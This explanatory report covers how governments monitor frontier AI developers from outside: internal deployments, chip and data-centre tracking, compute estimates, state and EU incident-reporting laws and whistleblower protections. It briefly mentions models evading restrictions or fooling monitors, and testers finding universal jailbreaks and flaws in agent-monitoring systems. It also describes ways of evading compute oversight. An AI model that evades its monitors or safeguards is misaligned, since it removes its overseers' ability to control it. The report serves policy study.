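# How governments monitor frontier AI development from outside, and when they intervene

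## What it means to monitor AI development from outside

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. A handful of private companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments take an interest because the same abilities could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and because a developer might lose control of a system it has built. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety, since nobody can reliably tell in advance which models will. The paper calls for regulators to have "visibility" into development. Outside monitoring means trying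 to get that visibility without stationing officials in the developer's organisation. Governments rely on public data, suppliers, reports required by law, tests of models that the developer supplies, and intelligence.

A frontier developer (a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day) is hard to overlook. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the small number of such firms as a reason to start regulation at the frontier, because the law can reach them without a massive increase in state capacity. Their small number does seem to make them easy to identify, but it helps governments much less in finding out what they are doing.

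### What a developer knows and a government does not

The developer of a new model knows when training will start and how much compute it will use. (Compute means the hardware and operations used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.) The developer tests the unfinished model and may or may not publish the results. Its staff see incidents, such as a safeguard failing or a model getting around its restrictions. Outsiders learn of these things when the developer chooses to tell them, when a law compels it to, or when somebody leaks the information.

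The gap is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work before or without public release. Outsiders can learn about a released model without its maker's cooperation, because users report problems, researchers probe it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model kept inside the company produces no such evidence, so regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or what staff use them for. These systems may also differ from the public ones in important ways. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they can grant permissions that no customer gets, such as launching a training run. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear from outside whether companies test internal systems as thoroughly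 as released ones, and acknowledges that its own account of internal practice is speculative because outsiders lack insight into it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that outsiders can't answer but developers can, or could by investigating. How far do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattack? What share of the company's internal inference (the computing used to run models for its own purposes) goes to internally deployed models rather than public ones? Do models work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? Has anyone tried to make the model fool its monitors? The paper also calls for developers to disclose shifts of compute and staff towards internal use, because such a shift would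 be an early sign that AI is taking over AI research. Since rival companies would want this information too, it proposes putting the details in confidential reports and publishing summaries.

A government cannot always get the information it lacks by demanding it. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its remit and then compels disclosure. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal systems, the regulator needs to know the training compute, capability and use to establish its remit, but has no authority to demand those facts until it has done so. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but the department would first have to know whom to ask.

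New generations of frontier models now come months apart, which leaves governments little time to study each one after its release. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues discussed Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said its staff had used widely during the later stages of the model's development. By 12 June, the company's latest models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the law firm interview in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, which *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites as a case of a company keeping a development internal. At the 2026 pace, a six-month lag could leave outsiders studying a model that its developer had already replaced.

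Changes within a model generation can also go unnoticed. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects new tools to it throughout February. By March the system may have substantially different abilities, yet no single change was large enough to require a report under criteria the company itself wrote. Companies also use their models internally to develop the next generation. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. This is a company's estimate of its own product, but if it is even roughly right, models that outsiders cannot see are speeding up the development of those they will see later.

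It is uncertain how much will stay hidden. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release, though the sample is small. Interviewees also said that commercial pressure, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities push against secrecy. OpenAI, a leading developer, conceded in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, its term for AI speeding up the development of AI, and that evaluations tied to release may not show governments enough. OpenAI has its own interests in this debate. In the same document, it asks Congress to override state laws on frontier safety and to give the federal testing body no power to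 block a release. But it also asks for periodic outside assessments of companies like itself, which makes its concession harder to dismiss as lobbying.

### Inside, outside and in between

A closer form of monitoring is the embedded evaluator, an external assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access. A resident inspector has a similar position, but with the state's authority. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. They also cite drug regulation, where pharmaceutical companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. This oversight begins long before a product goes on sale, whereas most AI rules tie their main duties to release.

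In the most extreme case, the state runs the project itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, analysed a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the effort to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would eliminate the information gap, and wants formal reporting duties within the project at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. The technical teams would know of a new danger first, and the leaders who could halt the work would still depend on what those teams reported to them.

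Some cases are close to the border between outside and inside monitoring. A developer may give an unreleased model to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, or to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. This is outside monitoring, because the testers see only what the developer supplied and nothing else the company is running. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone somewhat further and given both bodies access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers found several ways past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request), and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Officials examined something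 that customers never see, but the companies still chose which component to share.

A case from the same paper comes closer to embedding. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities that testing a supplied model would not have revealed. But his access was partial and temporary. He is also not a government official, so a government would learn what he found only if METR or Anthropic told it. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the assessor can examine things the developer did not select, and whether the access continues.

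### From signal to intervention

Information is useful to a government only if it can change what happens next. Four steps lead from one to the other.

1. **Signal.** Some piece of evidence reaches the government: a test result, an incident report, a satellite image of a new data centre.
2. **Threshold.** Officials compare the signal with a line that someone drew beforehand. A coverage threshold decides which developers or models a rule applies to. An intervention threshold, or trigger, marks the point at which a government is supposed to slow, restrict or stop an activity. Either can be a capability threshold, a line that depends on what a model can do.
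3. **Decision.** Somebody with authority judges whether the signal is sound and whether a response is worth its cost. Intervening when the danger was not real is a false alarm; failing to intervene when it was is a miss.
4. **Power used.** The government delays a release, restricts access, orders a fix or stops the work, if it has the legal and practical means.

All four steps have to fit into the lead time, which is the time between a warning signal and the harm it warns of. A government that prefers to stay out of AI development until a crisis needs the same four steps but has less time for each.

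Suppose a country's technology ministry has the power to delay the release of any model that can break into a well-defended company network, unaided, in at least half of test attempts. A developer gives the ministry a new model twelve weeks before its planned release. Three weeks later, testers report that it succeeded in seven attempts out of ten. That report is the signal, and it is above the threshold of five in ten. The decision takes longer than the tests did because officials rerun the trials, ask whether the developer's filters would keep ordinary users from getting the same help, and argue over whether a foreign competitor is about to release something similar. Eight weeks after the handover, the minister uses the ministry's power to postpone the release. If the feared harm was an attack by someone using the released model, the lead time was nine weeks and the government needed five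 of them. If the feared harm was theft of the model, the government was probably too late to help. The developer's staff had been using the model for ten weeks before the handover, so a thief could have taken it as much as thirteen weeks before officials had any signal.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long asked how an overseer should get its information. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress routinely looks for trouble. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agencies, and acts when they complain. According to Magazinnik's lecture notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, typical patrol tools include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing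 in the field and holding hearings, while fire alarms rely on access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators prefer alarms because other people do the work of watching and members of Congress can concentrate on matters their constituents care about.

Direct monitoring requires staff, time, a right to inspect and a way to recognise what the inspection finds. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) presents a formal model in which a legislature that spends the resources to monitor directly learns the truth. An AI inspector may spend those resources and still not learn it. OpenAI says policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the most capable models may be approaching the top scores on two of the benchmarks they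 would like companies to report.

An alarm is useful only if the overseer can believe it. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, an informed party tells the legislature whether a proposed policy is better or worse for the legislature than the existing one, and may be lying. An independent verifier reveals the truth with probability *v*, and a liar who is caught faces a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*. The legislature can learn from the message if the expected penalty is large enough to deter some lies, if the informant probably wants the same outcome, or if verification is likely. It can also learn if it sees somebody spend money or effort, since people rarely do so to bring about a trivial change. If none of these conditions holds, it learns nothing.

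The model also covers a developer's own reports, because the informant may be the supervised body itself. SB 53, a California law of 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for independent verification. That makes *v* small, so even a heavy fine does little to deter lying. A $1 million penalty with a 1% chance of exposure costs a liar $10,000 on average. Lupia and McCubbins suggest using rival informants, so that each fears correction by the other. That could work for released AI models, which competitors and researchers can examine. For internal AI models, the independent informants are mostly employees, who must notice a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their careers. Kwon and Casper add that incident reports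 and whistleblowers tell the regulator about failures but not about the normal operations it would need to compare them with.

The theory applies imperfectly to AI developers, because an agency exercises authority that Congress delegated and can withdraw, while a private developer does not. Magazinnik also presents a later criticism by the political scientist Rachel Potter, that agencies can use the procedures set for them to their own advantage. AI developers can do the same wherever the law lets them decide which changes to a model are big enough to report, as SB 53 does.

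### US federal policy since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the federal government of plans to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, outline how they would mitigate hazards, and disclose what their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) had found about biological and cyber threats and self-replication. The 10^26 figure determined which models the order covered. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that companies never had to run specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities. The order therefore gave officials signals without saying which of them should prompt action. President Trump revoked the order, the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, in January 2025. California and New York enacted their own laws before the end of that year. In June 2026, the federal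 government issued Executive Order 14409, on government access to frontier models before release, and an export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. The lawyers whom Slaughter and May interviewed call the two measures a shift from laissez-faire to active federal involvement, although the new order sets up a voluntary framework, whereas the 2023 order was binding.

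## Tracking chips, electricity and data centres

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a small city uses, all of which are much harder to hide than a developer's plans. A government that does not want to rely on developers' own reports can therefore count the hardware and work out how much computing a developer could be doing. This method, called compute accounting, multiplies the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second at its peak, the share of that peak it achieves on useful work (its utilisation), and the running time. Outsiders can usually estimate the number of chips and their peak speed, but mostly have to guess the utilisation and running time.

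Analysts often express capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, that would match it.

### Sales records, registries and location checks

Very few companies make AI chips or the equipment for producing them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. These companies, the chip designers and their distributors know what they sold and to whom, and customs and export licensing offices have records of shipments across borders. This information can be available before a chip is in use. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates the size of data centres, assumes that about three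 months pass between a chip's sale and its deployment.

Sales records are better at identifying who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten use data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them and another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

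Smugglers get around these records by diverting chips after a legal sale. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no paperwork for financial investigators or supply-chain analysts to follow. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. The width of the range gives some idea of how little the records show once chips leave legal channels.

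A chip registry would track chips after they are sold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes unique identifiers for advanced chips, a registry, and later a chain of custody with random audits. The registry's operator would know who holds each chip and where, but only as of the last report or inspection. Owners could file false reports, so inspectors would have to visit data centres and count the chips. The registry would also have to include fairly small purchases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow no more than about 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

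Location checks would use the chip itself to establish roughly where it is. In one design, a trusted server sends a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Such checks could soon reveal that a chip has been moved to another continent. They would not show who is using the chip, and if a smuggler disconnected it, the only evidence would be the missing reply.

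In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technological readiness of shipment tracking and data-centre inspections as high, meaning that there were no technical hurdles. They rated hardware-enabled location tracking as low, their grade for methods without even a functional prototype. Barnett also considers chips already in use considerably harder to track than newly made ones.

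### Satellite images, thermal images and permits

Governments with spy satellites have their own pictures of data centres, and anyone can buy commercial ones. Epoch AI buys high-resolution images and uses free ones from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which are blurry but frequent. It looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. It then follows construction at the site from cleared land to finished roofs. Thermal images from drones help show when the site starts operating.

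According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a government that watches construction may have a year or more of warning before the new capacity is running. Permits can give even earlier warning. Local authorities in the United States often publish them online, and a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit that lists the number and size of the generators. But permits describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so anyone relying on permits alone would have expected that capacity too soon.

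Epoch AI estimates a site's size mainly from its cooling, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. It converts the number and diameter of the fans into cooling capacity with a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit for the towers corresponds to about 212 MW. Epoch then converts cooling capacity into IT power (the power available to the computing equipment), and uses what it knows about which chips the owner has bought to convert IT power into computing capacity.

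About 80% of Epoch's IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch could check its cooling model against another figure, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Product specifications suggest that errors could be as large as a factor of two, although Epoch has not seen errors that large when it identified the equipment correctly. When it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Fairwater, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was obviously too high. Estimates are more reliable when several sources agree. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

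Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (also called xAI), follows with 946 MW, and Abilene is third with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are capacities, and a site may draw much less. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is mostly in smaller sites, sites outside the United States, where coverage is incomplete, and older facilities that Epoch leaves out.

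An owner can mislead observers who use these methods by choosing a building that looks ordinary. Amazon's standard data centres already have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips pack more power into the same space.

### Grid connections and power use

Utilities and grid operators know about large loads before anyone switches them on, because the customer must request a connection. Grid operators sometimes publish these requests. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests combining them with public data on electricity use, building permits, water consumption and job advertisements, so that an unexplained rise in several of these draws attention. Meter readings arrive only after the electricity has been used, but unlike connection requests,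 they show how power use varies over the day. A data centre draws a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of electricity. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some of them as large as 500 MW. A developer can also keep a site out of the utility's records for a time by running it on its own gas turbines, though turbines need air quality permits and are easy to photograph. Epoch AI finds that such sites almost always connect to the grid eventually.

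Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity, since chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 18% of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI, only 7% of its computing capacity. An analyst who knew only how much power each site had and assumed they used the same chips would overestimate the Chinese site's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Chips also become more efficient over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that their performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW building refitted with new chips after three years could do about four times as much computing with the same power.

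### From megawatts to training compute

Suppose an analyst concludes from satellite images that a site has 200 MW of IT power. Koopmanschap and Barten use a ratio of roughly one megawatt per thousand H100s, so that is enough for 200,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, which gives the site a peak of 2×10^20. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak, the site performs 8×10^19 FLOP per second, or about 7×10^24 FLOP a day.

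At that rate, one training run using the whole site would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, in about a day and a half, and 10^26, the threshold in the revoked US order of 2023, in a little over two weeks. These estimates depend heavily on the 40% figure, which satellite images don't show.

| Utilisation | FLOP per day | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
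| 20% | 3.5×10^24 | 2.9 | 28.9 |
| 30% | 5.2×10^24 | 1.9 | 19.3 |
| 40% | 6.9×10^24 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 8.6×10^24 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
| 60% | 10.4×10^24 | 1.0 | 9.6 |

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in their cost estimates, and at that rate the developer would cross 10^26 three days earlier. Using half the site for something else has the same effect as halving utilisation.

The 14.5-day estimate also depends on the site's true capacity and the number format the chips use. If the true capacity differs from the estimate by a factor of 1.4, the run takes about 10 or about 20 days. Chips work faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, so it counts an H100 at 1.979×10^15 FLOP per second, almost double the peak in the example. At that rate, the run takes about seven days. Combining these factors with utilisation, the time to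 reach 10^26 FLOP ranges from three and a half days, with high-end capacity, 60% utilisation and the faster format, to 40 days, with low-end capacity, 20% utilisation and the slower format.

Google's Omaha site is about this size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates its capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW. The chip figure uses the faster 8-bit count, so the seven-day result applies to Omaha. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

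The example suggests that governments can use physical monitoring to establish with fair confidence that a site could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP within weeks, but not whether such a run has started or already passed that threshold. Knowing that a site has this capacity is also becoming less useful, because so many sites now do. Epoch AI's site-by-site figures show more than a dozen with at least 200,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

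### Cloud customers and the law

Many developers rent their computing, and a cloud provider's records include details that photographs can't show, such as which account reserved the chips, how many, for how long and who paid. The provider has most of this information before the job begins, and a government could too if the law required the provider to check its customers and report on them. Such "know your customer" rules resemble those that require banks to check customers' identities. A customer could evade them by using a front company, or by dividing a job among several providers so that no single order looks large. The rules also wouldn't reach a developer that owns its data centres, because it has no provider to report on it.

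Belfield suggests going beyond identity checks by giving auditors of the largest data centres anonymised usage reports and letting them send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was busy, so the customer's data would stay private. Inspectors could later check that the chips they find match the reports.

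In the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had begun to require some of this. Belfield describes duties to notify the government about large data centres and large computing jobs that foreign customers run in data centres owned by US companies. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives the threshold for data centres as a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second, half the peak of the site in the example. When the order was revoked in January 2025, many of the rules it had called for remained in place until agencies rescinded them, as Caputo wrote that month.

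It is unclear which of those duties, if any, still bind cloud providers, or whether any federal rule now requires location checks on exported chips. Export controls on the chips themselves are separate from both. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme or something similar to enforce its existing policies and find out how others get around them.

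### Finding a hidden data centre

Large sites are easy to spot if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This is again because of cooling. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Towers look unusual beside a building that size, since only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

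The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one open analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to detect data centres. The program found every data centre in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public data. The detection rates are also only for facilities that nobody had disguised.

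Koopmanschap and Barten judge that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They do not give a probability of finding a deliberately hidden site. They think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, so no hidden cluster could be much larger than that. This limit is very loose, since it would allow a secret site as big as the largest known one.

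The worked example's assumptions show how much the detection limit matters. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would take 29 days to pass 10^25 FLOP and about nine and a half months to pass 10^26. A site with 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 in 29 days, while one with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. If a government is worried only about runs of 10^26 FLOP, it could at present be fairly relaxed about missing the smallest sites, but it would need to find a site with 100,000 chips in less than a month.

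Investigators can improve their chances by combining methods that fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and the suppliers of those components may have records of a site that the chip sellers do not know about. It also suggests using infrared images, news reports and social media posts, inspecting suspect sites, and checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. Satellites are more useful than inspections in a country that refuses to cooperate, because inspections need the host state's consent or a law that compels it. Military sites are especially difficult to inspect, because a state may want to keep inspectors out whether or not it has AI chips there.

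### What hardware does not reveal

An observer who knows a data centre's exact capacity may still not know how it is being used. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run an internal model that is helping to design its successor. The owner may also not be the user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user and three companies as users of Colossus 2. Epoch AI says that such arrangements are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of the building may not reveal them.

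Better algorithms make compute accounting less reliable each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the fast end, that tenfold drop would take less than seven months. After such a drop, the example site would need a day and a half for what now takes two weeks, and it would look the same from outside. The range is so wide that a government cannot confidently predict how small a site it will have to look for in 2028.

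Pre-training, the long initial run on a very large body of text, is no longer the only heavy use of compute that makes a model more capable. Developers train models further afterwards, and "reasoning" models do better when they compute for longer before they answer. Caputo argues that this undermines rules that treat the scale of pre-training as the sign of a dangerous model, and doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" is broad enough to cover these other uses. For physical monitoring, the problem is that an estimate of a site's total capacity includes all of this work but doesn't show whether a model is reasoning about how to improve AI or serving customers. Barnett suggests, however, that if dangerous amounts of reasoning need a lot of compute, they may be feasible only at large sites that governments would be watching anyway.

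A developer could also spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide that could host part of such a run, so it argues for tracking chips instead of buildings. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic such training produces between sites, or that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

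Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train the model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading openly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief with a copy would need no new building, grid connection or large order of chips. The only physical signal would be the original developer's data centre, which existed before the theft.

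## Required reports, incidents and whistleblowers

Governments depend on people who work inside data centres to learn what goes wrong there, because chip counts and satellite images show little of it. A few legislatures have begun to require developers to report such incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties. US federal law has no equivalent, although bills pending in Congress contain clauses on incidents.

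### What developers must report, and how fast

SB 53 requires only large developers to send summaries of internal-use risks, but all frontier developers must report each "critical safety incident", according to the law firm ZwillGen. The incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute text on the legal database Counsel Stack. New York requires the same four items.

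The state laws cover much the same companies. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* puts New York's threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the other two states' thresholds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large".

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. Signatories have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to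 health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

| Law | Who it covers | What they report | To whom | Deadline for incidents | Internal deployment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Critical safety incidents; internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | Included | $1 million per violation |
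| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Incident reports must say whether it was involved | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | Critical safety incidents; internal-use risk summaries | State emergency agency; incidents also to the attorney general | 72 hours from learning of it; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | Included | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
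| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Generally not for models used only in research | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Illinois deadline also starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer can't miss either deadline for an incident it never notices. Summaries of internal use are due to California's Cal OES quarterly, but the rule quoted on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets the developer choose another reasonable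 schedule and communicate it in writing.

The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Another amendment removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, so the state gets only confidential summaries of them. The maximum penalty is small for large AI developers. Under the EU's rules, a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million.

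Illinois has gone further than California in checking what developers report. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, and the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, which should make violations harder to hide, but an audit may not reveal a danger that the framework never mentioned.

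### Information requests from the European Commission

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information and documents from providers of general-purpose models without waiting for them to report. It can also obtain access to the models for evaluation. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

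The Commission sent its first binding requests in August 2026. It is unclear how the developers responded. Just before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office would probably begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security.

These requests partly solve the problem that Kwon and Casper identified, that a regulator must know about a system before it can demand information on it. The AI Office knows which companies sell models in Europe, but it may not know which internal models they have, so it cannot always ask about those models by name. It could get around this by asking about every model above a certain size, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer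 could therefore argue that its most advanced internal system is outside the Commission's authority.

### Whistleblower channels

Employees can tell a government what their employer left out of its reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent certain employees from making disclosures, or retaliating against those who do. The protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

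California's *SB 53* protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although the law requires that office to accept incident reports from the public. The company's account and an employee's account of the same event may therefore go to different offices, and the attorney general would need to compare them to find out whether the company had left something out.

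Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have this protection. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices something odd may not qualify. Contractors do not qualify, because the legislature removed them from the bill. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it. Illinois has added stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

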